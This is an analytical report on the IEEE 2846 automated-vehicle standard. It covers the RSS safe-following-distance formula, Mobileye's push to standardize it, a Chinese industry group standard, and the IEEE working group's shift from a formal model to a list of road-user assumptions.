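# IEEE 2846 and the standardization of assumptions in automated-vehicle safety models

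## Why an automated vehicle must make assumptions about other road users

IEEE 2846 is a technical standard listing the assumptions about other road users' behaviour that engineers must consider when designing automated vehicles to drive safely. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, issued it in April 2022. An automated vehicle needs such assumptions even when it is only following another car.

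The car in front may brake at any moment, and the automated car behind it cannot predict how hard. If the designers allow for everything physically possible, including the car in front stopping instantly, the automated car will stay so far back that other drivers keep pulling into the gap, and it will have to drop back again each time. If they allow only for gentle braking, the automated car will fit into traffic but follow too closely to avoid a crash when the car in front makes an emergency stop.

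Following another car is the easy case. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car surrounded by other cars on a multi-lane highway. Its driver can do nothing to guarantee that none of them will swerve into it, and a rule against ever being surrounded would amount to "staying in the parking lot". IEEE (2022), in slides introducing the standard, gives a similar example of a pedestrian who could, in principle, jump sideways into the road without warning. A driver who expected that of everyone on the pavement would have to drive very slowly down every shopping street.

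Human drivers learn from experience roughly what to expect of other road users. In a white paper on applying the standard, IEEE (2023) argues that automated vehicles also need assumptions about how others will behave. Unlike a human driver's expectations, these assumptions can be written down by engineers, so other people can dispute them.

### The terms

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. The ego vehicle is the vehicle whose behaviour engineers are designing or judging. Other road users are all other vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians and other people on or near the road.

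A safety-related model represents safety-relevant driving behaviour based on assumptions about other road users. It can be an equation, a set of rules or a description of what to do in particular scenarios. Some of these models plan the ego vehicle's motion, while others check a plan that other software has produced.

In IEEE 2846, an assumption is a bound on a kinematic property of another road user, such as its speed or braking rate. For example, a vehicle may assume that the car ahead will brake at no more than some maximum rate. The number chosen for that maximum, such as 8 m/s², is the assumption's value. A car braking at that rate from 108 km/h stops in just under four seconds. The standard covers only reasonably foreseeable behaviour, which it defines by whether the behaviour is technically possible and how credibly or measurably it occurs.

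Response time, finally, is the delay between a dangerous change and the start of braking or steering.

### From a braking rate to a safe distance

New drivers learn to stay two seconds behind the car in front. Mobileye, Intel's subsidiary for driver-assistance and automated-driving technology, describes this as an intuitive way to keep a safe distance without calculating speeds, reaction time or braking power. A computer can do the calculation. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, all of Mobileye, published a formula for it in 2017 as part of a model they named Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). With shorter symbols than theirs, it reads:

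$$d = \left[ v_r t + \frac{a t^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a t)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B} \right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ is the speed of the ego vehicle (at the rear), $v_f$ is the speed of the car in front, and $t$ is the response time. The ego vehicle's maximum acceleration during the response time is $a$, its minimum braking afterwards is $b$, and the front car's maximum braking is $B$. The safe distance, $d$, is the smallest gap at which the ego vehicle avoids a collision if every assumption holds.

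The formula covers a case in which the car in front brakes as hard as the assumption allows and the ego vehicle does not start braking until its response time has passed. The first term is the distance the ego vehicle covers during that time at its original speed. The second is the extra distance it covers if it is accelerating. The third is its braking distance from the slightly higher speed it has then reached, under the pessimistic assumption that it brakes only at its guaranteed minimum rate. The formula subtracts the last term, the distance the car in front travels before it stops, because the ego vehicle can use that stretch of road as well. The small plus sign outside the brackets sets any negative result to zero, as when the car in front is pulling away fast.

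Comparing where the two vehicles stop is enough because the derivation assumes that the ego vehicle brakes less hard than the car in front. Once their speeds are equal, the gap can only shrink until both have stopped, so if they have not collided by then, they will not collide. The derivation covers a single lane and excludes reversing.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The ego vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s, then brakes at no less than 4 m/s². It covers 15 m at its initial speed during the response, another 0.25 m because of the acceleration, and up to about 120 m while braking, so it needs up to roughly 135 m to stop. How much of that distance the gap between the cars must provide depends on how hard the car in front is assumed to brake.

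| Assumed maximum braking of the car in front | Distance it covers while stopping | Safe distance | Gap in seconds at 30 m/s | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 75 m | 60 m | 2.0 | 1,650 |
| 8 m/s² | 56 m | 79 m | 2.6 | 1,280 |
| 10 m/s² | 45 m | 90 m | 3.0 | 1,130 |
| No limit | 0 m | 135 m | 4.5 | 770 |

The last column is calculated for cars that are 5 m long and keep exactly the safe distance. On these figures, a lane carries about a third less traffic when cars assume that the car ahead can brake at up to 10 m/s² than when they assume a limit of 6 m/s². With no limit, the ego vehicle has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this rules out a normal flow of traffic.

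Assuming a lower value creates a risk of collision. Suppose the designers chose 6 m/s², the ego vehicle keeps its 60 m, and the car in front brakes at 8 m/s². That car stops in about 19 m less than they allowed for, and an ego vehicle braking at exactly 4 m/s² hits it at about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h. If the car in front brakes at 10 m/s², the impact speed is about 56 km/h. The ego vehicle may well brake hard enough to avoid a collision, since this would take about 4.8 m/s² in the first case and about 5.4 m/s² in the second. But the formula no longer guarantees safety, because avoiding a collision now depends on the ego vehicle braking harder than 4 m/s².

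The ego vehicle's own figures matter just as much to the result. If its response time doubles to one second, the 79 m gap grows to 103 m. If it can guarantee braking of 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap shrinks to 39 m. A car with those better brakes could allow for braking of 10 m/s² by the car ahead and still follow at about 50 m. That is closer than the car with weaker brakes, whose designers allowed for only 6 m/s². An observer therefore can't infer a company's assumptions from the gaps its cars leave.

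A manufacturer can measure and improve its own car's response time and brakes, but it cannot do the same for the brakes, tyres and driver of the car in front. Somebody therefore has to decide how hard to assume that car might brake, and this is the only one of the four numbers that counts as an assumption in the IEEE sense.

### Agreeing on the assumption and agreeing on the value

In July 2020, while the standard was still a draft, its working group asked in the slides *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance* (2020) what maximum braking an automated vehicle should assume for a leading car. One could answer in general terms, that there must be some maximum and any sound model of following has to account for it, or give a specific number.

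Few would dispute that a car-following model should account for braking by the car ahead, since physics is enough to show it. The published standard requires models to consider such behavior. For an ego vehicle driving behind another road user, IEEE's January 2022 slides list a single assumption, that the other's braking stays at or below a maximum. The slides give this maximum as a symbol without a value, and use the same symbol for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. A company that chooses 6 m/s² and one that chooses 10 m/s² have therefore both considered maximum braking, though in the example above their cars follow at 60 m and 90 m respectively.

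The number is harder to agree on, because it depends on both fact and preference. Traffic recordings can help establish how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s². For example, *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) follows IEEE 2846 for the form of the bounds in four scenarios and takes the numerical values from realistic traffic data. But people who accept the same recordings could still disagree about how rare an event must be before a designer may leave it out, since a stricter answer increases safety but also lengthens gaps and slows traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which a higher value makes reality less likely to break the assumption but makes the driving more defensive. They wanted regulation to set the numbers, with room for different values on wet or icy roads.

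When an automated vehicle is following another vehicle, IEEE 2846 specifies which of the other road users' actions designers must put a limit on. A separate document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives approaches for setting those limits. The IEEE working group's home page, *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, describes that document as a recommended practice. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a paper that proposes measures of how predictable an automated vehicle is to the people around it, describes IEEE 2846 less exactly, as specifying what other agents may reasonably do.

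### What a consensus standard can bind anyone to

Whether that separation matters depends on how binding the standard is. IEEE says in the notices at the front of its standards that their use is wholly voluntary. A standard gains legal or commercial weight when, for instance, a regulator refers to it or a customer writes it into a contract.

The standard's authority otherwise comes from the process used to develop it, which the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) runs under its *Standards Board Operations Manual*. A committee files a project authorization request (PAR), which sets out the project's title, scope and purpose for IEEE's approval. A working group then writes a draft, and a balloting group votes on it. Balloting group members classify themselves by interest, for example as producers, users or general interest, and no category may make up more than a third of the group. Each voter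 has one vote, whether the voters are individuals or companies. The first ballot stays open for at least 30 days and may run longer if fewer than 75% of the members have responded. Members who vote against the draft should say what changes in wording would lead them to approve it. The group handling comments must consider every comment, but it decides whether to change the text.

Consensus in this sense falls well short of unanimity. IEEE (2022) also lists the principle that no party should dominate, and the supervising committee must report any sign of dominance. These safeguards are real but limited. The one-third cap applies to the people who vote on a finished draft, while the people who write it are subject only to the looser rule against dominance. There is also no outside check on the substance, and IEEE states in its notices that it does not itself test or verify the soundness of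 the judgments in its standards.

A standard's normative text defines what it takes to conform and binds those who choose to follow the standard, while its informative text only explains or advises. Under IEEE SA rules, "shall" marks a requirement that allows no deviation, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. The rules also let a standard call for independent assessment on safety grounds, but not dictate which testing body does it. IEEE SA classifies documents by strength. A standard contains mandatory requirements, whereas a recommended practice sets out procedures that IEEE prefers. The list of assumptions in IEEE 2846 is therefore normative text in the strongest type of document IEEE publishes, while the advice on finding values is in a weaker type.

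Mobileye originally sought to have RSS itself made a standard, and a Chinese industry alliance had already based one on it. IEEE instead produced a list of assumptions that companies with rival models could all accept. The January 2022 slides nevertheless described it as the only automated-vehicle safety standard to offer "a framework for acceptable risk". In the worked example, the choice between 60 m and 90 m determines how much risk is accepted, and the list leaves that choice to whoever sets the number. A shared list might still help settle disputes, because critics and regulators would know which numbers to ask each company for. It might also let a company present a number it chose for itself as the product of an official standard. To find out which it does, we need to look at the standard's history, its text and its use since 2022.

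## Mobileye's model proposed as a standard and adopted by a Chinese alliance, 2017–2020

From the outset, Mobileye wanted its model to become a standard. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues listed standardizing safety assurance as the first aim of their 2017 paper, meaning agreed minimum requirements for every self-driving car and a way to verify them. That October, Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive and a co-author of the paper, presented the model at the World Knowledge Forum in Seoul. Intel, which had bought most of Mobileye two months earlier, promised in its press release that a car following the formula would not cause accidents "for which it can be blamed". Shashua also called for standards that "definitively assign accident fault" when human-driven and self-driving cars collide, according to Fleet News Daily's *Intel and Mobileye Strive to Prove Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2017).

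### Danger and the proper response

RSS combines the safe-distance formula with a definition of danger and a rule for getting out of it. Under Mobileye's rule for following another car, the automated car brakes as soon as the gap is shorter than the safe distance, and continues until it has restored that distance or stopped. Mobileye's undated brochure *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS)* calls the last moment before the gap becomes shorter than the safe distance the "danger threshold". The "proper response" is what the car must do once it crosses that threshold.

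The ego vehicle in the earlier example, which travels at 30 m/s and assumes the car ahead may brake at up to 8 m/s², needs a gap of 79 m. At 78 m its situation counts as dangerous, even if the car ahead is holding a steady speed and nobody on board would notice anything wrong. Braking at 4 m/s² for a quarter of a second is enough to end the danger, because it slows the ego vehicle to 29 m/s and, if the other car stays at 30 m/s, reduces the safe distance to about 71 m. In 2019 Intel proposed building the same early, gentle braking into cars with human drivers, to supplement emergency braking systems that wait until a collision is imminent.

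Mobileye has another formula for sideways distance. When a car cuts in, the ego vehicle brakes to restore the gap and, if a crash looks imminent, also steers away. Mobileye's public page describes the remaining rules in words. The ego vehicle must give way to a driver who wrongly takes its right of way, and must be cautious where visibility is limited, for example outside a school at drop-off time. It must also avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another, even if that means crossing a lane line.

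In a car that uses RSS, other software plans the driving, and a separate layer checks each planned action and rejects any that could lead to a dangerous situation. Intel (2019), in a news release of 8 January, recommended this separation because the planning software relies on probabilistic AI, whereas the checks follow fixed rules. An academic account, Hasuo's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), similarly describes RSS as less about how to drive than about breaking safety down into conditions that engineers can check.

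Intel and Mobileye called RSS "technology-neutral" because its checking layer works with any planner. That description is fair for sensors and planning software, but a company with a different safety model would still have had to adopt Mobileye's definitions of danger and proper response. Mobileye was already using those definitions in its test cars in Jerusalem.

### Leaving the values to regulators

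Mobileye's 2017 paper left the model's parameter values to be discussed with regulators, preferably as early as possible, and the company did not ask anyone to standardize them. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the values as "reasonable and foreseeable" assumptions about the worst behaviour of other drivers, and says they set a "culturally sensitive" balance between safety and usefulness. Mobileye's brochure also says users can tune the formulas to particular countries and situations.

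Under this division of labour, engineers supply the formulas and governments supply the numbers, which also determine who is at fault in a crash. Suppose a regulator had set the maximum braking of the car ahead at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle kept the required 79 m, and the car ahead then braked at 10 m/s². An ego vehicle braking at exactly 4 m/s² would hit it at about 34 km/h, but would not be at fault because it had done everything RSS required. Had the regulator chosen 10 m/s² instead, the required distance would have been 90 m, and the ego vehicle would have been at fault for following at 79 m.

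### Why a supplier wanted a standard

Shashua argued publicly that without an agreement on safety, there was a "very real risk" that self-driving cars would never save lives, according to The Times of Israel's *Mobileye's CEO sets out formula for safe and cheap self-driving cars*. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues feared a "winter of autonomous driving", in which the industry would promise too much and then lose its funding. They also knew of no standard for the bad driving decisions a car can make even when its hardware and software work as designed. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, deals with hardware failures and software bugs.

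The paper's case for filling the gap with a formal model is largely statistical. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per million hours of driving. The paper assumes that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer, a target it takes from airbags and aviation. That would mean one fatal accident per billion hours, or 30 billion miles at an average of 30 miles per hour.

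Even that distance might not be enough. The paper proves that a car that crashes on average once every *N* hours has at least an $e^{-2}$, or about 13%, chance of driving *N* hours without a crash. When crashes are rare, the chance is closer to 37%. So *N* hours without a crash can't reliably distinguish such a car from one that never crashes. Engineers also have to restart the count if they change a line of the planning code.

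Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues were also dissatisfied with the alternatives. A company can reduce the number of times its safety drivers have to take over by testing on quiet roads, and it can tune its software to pass a fixed set of test scenarios. Even if engineers show that a simulator predicts the crash rate of one version of the software, the next version may do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not reproduce their confusion.

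According to Mobileye's brochure, engineers can prove the RSS model correct and then need to test only whether the car implements it correctly. That would be valuable to a supplier, which could sell the same layer to many carmakers without driving billions of miles for each.

The argument against counting miles is sound for very rare accidents, but the proof replaces less testing than the brochure implies. The proof shows only what happens if its assumptions hold. Only traffic data can show how often real drivers brake harder than 8 m/s². The car also has to detect other road users, and the paper itself calls for about 100,000 hours of recorded driving for its sensing system. Hasuo likewise asks what RSS still needs before it can yield a safety proof for automated driving.

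Liability gave Mobileye another reason. In a sceptical report on one of Shashua's talks, The Register's *Mobileye's autonomous cars are heading to California* (2018) conceded that apportioning blame for an accident requires definitions, but added that Shashua's purpose was more specifically to prove that an autonomous car had done the right thing. Regulators had not yet decided who should be liable. In CTech's *Intel's Lobbying Power Essential for Driverless Car Push, Says Mobileye CEO*, Shashua said that Mobileye could reach regulators in Israel by itself but needed Intel to reach those in the United States. Intel had agreed in March 2017 to buy Mobileye for $15.3 billion.

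The model's safety guarantee is also stronger if everyone uses it, because the cars of a company that adopts it alone still share the road with drivers who may not follow it. *Vision Zero* (2019), which extends RSS to driver assistance, claims that accidents caused by driving decisions could disappear if all road users kept to the RSS values. In an April editorial, Intel (2019) compared careful driving among humans to a social contract that is too vague to enforce, and presented RSS as a digital version of that contract.

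Finally, Mobileye had products to sell. VentureBeat reported that the self-driving kit the company agreed to supply for public transport in China included RSS. A Chinese-language company statement published by 环球网 (2019) (Huanqiu, a news site) called for the rapid development of safety standards and also listed the year's business, including a project with Beijing's public bus company, a deal to put Mobileye's driver assistance into Great Wall cars for export, and 28 new design contracts. Intel (2020) told a US House of Representatives hearing that technology companies should face the same rules as established carmakers and have places on federal advisory bodies, and offered RSS as a model consistent with those principles.

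### Partners and supporters, 2018–2019

Jack Weast was Mobileye's vice president for automated-vehicle standards and a senior engineer at Intel. His Intel slides for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describe talks with competitors, customers and governments, as well as RSS research centres at universities in the United States, China and the European Union. Mobileye hoped RSS would become "a rallying point for the entire industry".

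Baidu, the Chinese technology company, was the most important early adopter. Intel's *Baidu to Integrate Mobileye's Responsibility Sensitive Safety Model Into Apollo Program* (2018) announced in July 2018 that Baidu would build RSS into Apollo, its open-source driving platform, and Apollo Pilot, the version it was developing for Chinese carmakers. At the CES technology show in January 2019, Baidu demonstrated what Intel called the world's first open-source implementation of RSS. Intel took the demonstration as evidence that the model was useful "with or without Mobileye technology or support".

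Open code lets other companies use RSS without buying anything from Mobileye, but Baidu was itself a customer. Under the same 2018 agreement, it chose Mobileye's camera kit for the system it was offering to Chinese carmakers, according to Vision Systems Design's *Baidu to deploy computer vision hardware and software from Intel* (2018). Intel's account includes no figures, such as the values Baidu chose or how often the RSS layer overruled the planner. The demonstration showed that another company could implement RSS but did not measure how much safer RSS made Apollo.

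Intel announced in January 2019 that Valeo, a French car-parts supplier, would fund public research on RSS, contribute to draft standards and sit on the relevant committees. The two companies aimed to promote an RSS-based standard in China, Europe and the United States, according to S&P Global's *Valeo, Mobileye enter partnership for autonomous vehicle safety standard*.

Some of the other support Mobileye listed was weaker than it appeared. The company's brochure includes the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, among the organizations that had "lent their support". The basis given is a RAND report that cited RSS as a way to put a safety envelope around a car. Arizona's Institute for Automated Mobility planned to base its research on RSS, but Intel was the institute's first partner.

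In July 2019, Intel and ten other companies, including Audi, BMW, Volkswagen and Baidu, published a white paper titled *Safety First for Automated Driving*. MobileSyrup (2019) called it an extension of RSS, but Mobileye said only that the paper's section on planning the drive includes RSS. Wood, Robbel and colleagues (2019) say in the white paper that it is not a standard, although they hoped to contribute to one.

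### The Chinese alliance's standard

Intel's release of 8 January 2019 also announced that "China ITS" (intelligent transportation systems) had approved a proposal to use RSS as the basis for a forthcoming safety standard. At that point the alliance had agreed only that a working group should write the standard. The group was to define safety thresholds, dangerous situations and proper responses, and to develop ways of measuring each in driving scenarios particular to China.

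Intel, which owned the model under discussion, was to chair the group and lead the drafting. The other members it named were the Research Institute of Highway, Tsinghua University, Tongji University, the mapping company Autonavi and the Beijing Traffic Planning Committee, with more to follow. None of these named members was a carmaker, although carmakers would have to build cars to the resulting standard.

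Mobileye lists the outcome on its RSS page as *Technical Requirement of Safety Assurance of AV Decision Making*, number 0116-2019. According to the page, the alliance approved a "1.0 standard" that uses RSS to define the basic principles of safe planning, including minimum safe distance, dangerous situation and proper response. Searches for the number have found neither the Chinese text nor an official record, so the contents are known here only from Mobileye's short description.

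That description omits the drafting organizations and the date of issue. The standard's number suggests that it was issued in 2019, but a Mobileye post that seems to date from 2020 still describes the Chinese standard as forthcoming. The post repeats Intel's January 2019 wording almost exactly, so Mobileye probably just failed to update it.

Mobileye also does not say whether the standard contains any values, which is the more important omission. If the drafters specified a figure, such as 8 m/s² for the maximum braking of the car ahead, they decided for their members how cautiously an automated car should follow. If they left the values in the formula as symbols, each company can still choose its own. The plan to define safety thresholds for China is consistent with either possibility, because a threshold can be a formula or a number.

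### The legal weight of a group standard

Intel described China ITS as "the standards body for the world's largest passenger vehicle market". In its brochure, Mobileye called it the standards body under China's transport ministry. Both descriptions are wrong, or at least badly misleading. Mobileye elsewhere calls it the China ITS Industry Alliance, and industry alliances are among the many organizations in China that may publish voluntary standards.

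The alliance is very probably 中关村中交国通智能交通产业联盟, an intelligent-transport industry alliance that publishes a series marked T/ITS. Its *自动驾驶车辆道路测试与示范应用安全员技能素质要求和评价方法* (2023) covers the skills of safety operators in road tests. The cover labels it a "group standard", numbered T/ITS 0132.1-2023, that replaces number 0132 of 2020. A standard numbered 0116 from 2019 fits the same sequence, so this report gives Mobileye's number in full as T/ITS 0116-2019.

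Chinese law recognizes five categories of standard, and only some national standards are mandatory. The table is based on *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide. Its compiler used language models, verified the list with experts in China, and warns that it is not authoritative.

| Category | Mark | Who issues it | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National, mandatory | GB | National standards authorities | Everyone: nobody may make, sell or import a product that does not comply |
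| National, recommended | GB/T | National standards authorities | Nobody, though the state encourages its use |
| Sectoral | Varies, such as JT for transport | Government departments | Nobody, though the state encourages its use |
| Local | DB | Provincial and some city authorities | Nobody, though the state encourages its use in the area |
| Group | T/ | Associations, alliances and similar bodies | Members that agree to it and others that choose to |
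| Enterprise | Q/ | A single company | The company itself, for its own products |

The rules of the China ITS Association, a different body with a confusingly similar name, support the entry for group standards (中国智能交通协会, 2022). The association says it issues standards for its members and the public to adopt voluntarily. These may address fields not yet covered by national or industry standards, but they must not conflict with the law or mandatory national standards.

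In February 2021, China's industry and transport ministries and its national standardization administration (工业和信息化部、交通运输部、国家标准化管理委员会) set the official framework by issuing *国家车联网产业标准体系建设指南（智能交通相关）*, a guide to the system of standards for connected vehicles and intelligent transport. A national technical committee (全国智能运输系统标准化技术委员会), separate from the alliance, later explained its own plan for the field in *智能运输系统标准体系（2024 年）起草说明* (2024).

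A group standard can still acquire legal force if an authority writes it into a permit or a procurement rule, or if companies put it in a contract. It can also supplement a mandatory standard with more detail. For example, *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* lists a group standard that guides police in investigating crashes of automated vehicles, alongside the mandatory national standard on the data these vehicles must record. T/ITS 0116-2019 could gain a similar role, but Mobileye names no authority that requires it and no company that has built a car to meet it.

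Mobileye's listing is also weak evidence of whether the standard remains in force. In August 2026 the same page still described IEEE 2846 as forthcoming, more than four years after IEEE published it, so the page may also omit a revision or withdrawal of the Chinese standard. The alliance does revise its documents, as it did with number 0132. A mandatory standard on the safety of automated driving systems, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027, and no group standard may then set technical requirements below it.

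## How the IEEE working group replaced a formal model with a list of assumptions, 2019–2022

Mobileye's campaign for a standard reached IEEE on November 7, 2019, when the IEEE SA Standards Board approved project P2846, *Formal Model for Safety Considerations in Automated Vehicle Decision Making*. (The P marks a standard still in preparation.) Approval allows a group to start work but does not endorse the result. The board approved 22 new projects that day, according to IEEE SA (2019). It also withdrew three projects on connected and automated vehicles from the committee that was to oversee P2846.

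Intel announced the project in December. In the announcement, which the Edge AI and Vision Alliance republished as *IEEE to Define a Formal Model for Safe Automated Vehicle Decision-Making*, Intel promised a mathematical model of a vehicle's decisions, built from formal rules. Engineers could verify the model mathematically, any company could apply it, and local governments could adjust it to their region. The standard would also include a method and tools for testing whether a vehicle conformed. Intel offered RSS as the starting point, and Jack Weast, who worked for both Intel and Mobileye, was to chair the working group.

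Under this plan, a government could have set the assumed braking of the car ahead at 8 m/s², and an inspector could have tested whether an automated car kept the resulting distance of 79 m. According to the announcement, regulators needed such thresholds before they could grant automated vehicles their "driver's licenses", and IEEE expected to publish a first version within a year.

The press took this as good news for Mobileye. Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS* recalled that Shashua had accused the chipmaker NVIDIA earlier that year of copying RSS in its own model, Safety Force Field (SFF). The article suggested that an IEEE standard might vindicate RSS, or might "depoliticize" it by making it vendor neutral.

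NVIDIA also had a link to the project through Riccardo Mariani of the IEEE Computer Society, one of two IEEE bodies that sponsored the proposal. He was also NVIDIA's vice president of industry safety, according to the copy of the announcement published by Semiconductor Digest. In his quoted statement, Mariani welcomed the development of "open, formal models", in the plural, and did not mention RSS.

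### The kickoff meeting

The working group first met on 30 January 2020, for a full day at Intel's campus in San Jose, California. Weast took the chair and appointed an Intel colleague, Ignacio Alvarez, as temporary secretary. According to the revised minutes (IEEE, 2020), nine organizations committed to taking part: six chip companies (Intel, NVIDIA, Arm, Infineon, NXP and Qualcomm), Baidu, the engineering consultancy Exponent and National Taiwan University. None was a carmaker. Bosch, the car-parts supplier, meant to join but first had to upgrade its IEEE membership. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was undecided.

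An IEEE official then asked whether anyone held patents that might apply to the standard. Intel declared patents and pending patents on RSS, and NVIDIA declared pending patents on SFF. Each promised IEEE a letter of assurance, which states the terms, if any, on which a patent holder would license patents that users of a standard cannot avoid. If the group had adopted either model, every other company would therefore have had an interest in the patent holder's licensing terms. Although Intel had called RSS "open", publishing a formula and open-source code does not determine who may charge for using it.

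Three people presented technical proposals, in alphabetical order. Maria Elli of Intel explained RSS, Karl Greb of NVIDIA explained SFF, and Surya Styavolu of Sirab Technologies presented a vehicle guidance system. The group put off the open technical questions about RSS and SFF until its next meeting.

The idea that eventually became the standard also came up in the discussion at this first meeting. A participant, whom the minutes do not name, proposed that the group seek agreement on reasonable assumptions and parameters "outside the context of any specific formal model", arguing that nearly all formal models need them. This was an alternative to starting from RSS, which Intel had announced as the industry's starting point only six weeks earlier. The group did not vote on the proposal that day.

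### What the rival models had in common

Comparing the models shows why the proposal makes sense. RSS uses a safe distance, while SFF uses the space each road user would pass through during a safety manoeuvre such as hard braking. Under SFF, the ego vehicle must not act in a way that makes those spaces overlap. The group added a third contribution, Rulebooks, to its survey later in 2020. A Rulebook ranks driving rules by priority, so that a vehicle unable to obey all of them breaks the least important. For instance, the vehicle might cross a lane line to avoid hitting a cyclist.

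These models specify good driving differently, and a company that had built its software around one would have had much to redo if IEEE had required another. But all of them depend on what the car in front might do. In the earlier example, that car stops within 75 m or 45 m, depending on how hard it brakes. An engineer using SFF has to know which of these stretches of road the car will occupy, and an engineer using a Rulebook needs the same information to judge whether a planned path risks breaking the rule against collisions. Engineers can therefore agree that each model requires a limit on the other car's braking without choosing between the models.

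Agreeing only on assumptions leaves open how a safety model uses them to determine the ego vehicle's behavior. A model also defines when a situation becomes dangerous, what the vehicle must then do and which rule gives way. Two companies could assume the same maximum braking and still disagree about all of that.

### Redrafting the scope

The group did not settle the project's scope at the kickoff meeting. It asked five people to narrow the PAR: Weast, Kevin Gay of Uber, Qi Hommes of Waymo, Bert Doedderker of Audi's self-driving subsidiary AID, and Philip Koopman of Edge Case Research, an autonomous-systems safety company. They were to clarify how the standard related to the "perceived 'safety'" of an automated vehicle, and to discuss how "driving safely" differed from "safety considerations" in decision-making.

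The second question was central to Intel's plan. In the December announcement, Weast had said the standard would help answer "what it means for an AV to drive safely". The project's title referred only to a model for safety considerations, which is a narrower claim because a car can take the right things into account and still drive badly. Three of the five redrafters worked for companies developing automated vehicles, and Hommes took part although Waymo had not yet decided whether to join. NVIDIA had nobody on this team. Greb instead joined the other two teams that the group set up that day, one on terminology and one on how the project fitted with other standards.

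Weast was to combine the team's proposals, which gave him some influence over the wording. The public documents do not show who suggested which change, or what Koopman or anyone else argued. The IEEE working group's documents page has minutes only for the kickoff meeting.

By mid-2020 the project had a new title, *Assumptions for Models in Safety-Related Automated Vehicle Behavior*. In a status report for March to June, IEEE (2020) gave the project's scope as the minimum set of reasonable assumptions to consider in foreseeable scenarios, methods for verifying conformance, and "an example model conformant with the standard". The group had sent a revised PAR back to IEEE's New Standards Committee for review. It had also elected Hommes as vice chair and Gay as secretary, so two of its three officers now came from companies with their own vehicles on the road.

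RSS could have been the example model. An example is weaker than a required model, because a company could ignore it and still conform. But an engineer or regulator new to the subject would probably have started from the only model that IEEE had printed and labelled conformant. None of the public documents names the model the group had in mind. Intel had a finished formula and chaired the group, so it was well placed to supply the model.

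### Why measuring safe driving led back to assumptions

Weast explained the new direction at the Automated Vehicle Symposium in July 2020. His slides, *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance*, listed his titles at both Intel and Mobileye and credited material to the IEEE group, a task force of the engineering society SAE, and Arizona's Institute for Automated Mobility. Before discussing P2846, he presented RSS as a "performance benchmark for regulators" and then went through proposed measurements of automated driving, several of which used RSS directly.

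One of them, the minimum safe distance factor, divides the distance a vehicle keeps by the distance RSS requires. A car that keeps exactly the safe distance scores 1, and a lower score means it is too close. Another counts a violation when the ego vehicle itself causes a gap that is too short both lengthwise and sideways. A third records whether the ego vehicle then responds at the right time and rate.

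One slide read "But what are we really measuring?" and the next read "Assumptions!" In the earlier example, the score depends on the assumed braking. The car that assumes braking of no more than 6 m/s² follows at 60 m and scores 1 by its own assumption. The same driving scores about 0.76 if the examiner assumes 8 m/s², and about 0.67 at 10 m/s². An examiner cannot tell whether the car is too close without first choosing a braking assumption.

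Weast concluded that industry and government had to agree on what a vehicle's safety model should assume. He asked, for example, how fast an automated vehicle should expect a hidden pedestrian to be moving. An answer would have to be a number, but he described a more modest scope for the project: a required minimum set of assumptions, "informative attributes of safety models", verification methods and an example model.

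The talk is the best evidence of Weast's own position. He was publicly arguing for the list of assumptions half a year after the kickoff meeting, so the group did not impose the change on a chairman who openly resisted it. He was also still promoting RSS, now as a basis for measurements that other organizations were developing. Intel and Mobileye therefore had another way to get their formula to regulators if IEEE did not adopt it.

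### The task forces

The group divided the drafting among four task forces in the first half of 2020. The first chose the driving scenarios and worked out what to assume about road users in each. It began with four scenarios, including one in which a pedestrian crosses the street, where it identified assumptions about the pedestrian's speed, acceleration, direction, turning rate and reaction time. The second surveyed existing models, naming RSS, SFF and Rulebooks, to find the attributes that suitable models shared. The third collected definitions, and the fourth looked for overlaps and contradictions with other standards, such as ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when a vehicle's systems work as intended.

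The second task force had the most delicate job, because a list of model attributes could be used either as a neutral description of what the models had in common or as a set of requirements that some of them would not meet. The three examples of attributes it gave were that a model apply to all traffic scenarios, be technology neutral and be possible to simulate.

The group had five task forces by the end of the year. The fifth probably dealt with conformance, since the late-2020 draft had a section on it and none of the original four had been assigned that subject. In its report for July to December, IEEE (2020) described three main parts of the draft: scenarios with their assumptions, the common attributes of "suitable" models, and methods for demonstrating conformance. The report no longer included the example model among them and did not explain why.

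That report included a caution that the models the group had reviewed all used formal methods, and that the list of attributes might look different for other types, "such as ML models" (models based on machine learning). This was a serious limitation for a list headed "suitable". A company's machine-learning model might have failed to match the list simply because the task force had never studied that kind of model.

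The membership also broadened. Semiconductor firms had filled most of the places in January. Weast counted more than 25 member organizations in July, and by December the chipmaker AMD, the testing company Foretellix, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the carmaker Rivian and the self-driving companies Aurora and Nuro had joined.

### From "suitable" to "contributed"

By January 2022 the draft was nearly final, and the IEEE slides from that month show how much the project had changed. The table compares the four versions of the project's scope.

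| Stage | Main content | Place of the safety models | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | A formal mathematical model of vehicle decisions | RSS as the starting point | A test method and tools to assess a vehicle's conformance |
| Mid-2020 | A minimum set of reasonable assumptions in foreseeable scenarios | One example model that conforms | Verification methods for conformance |
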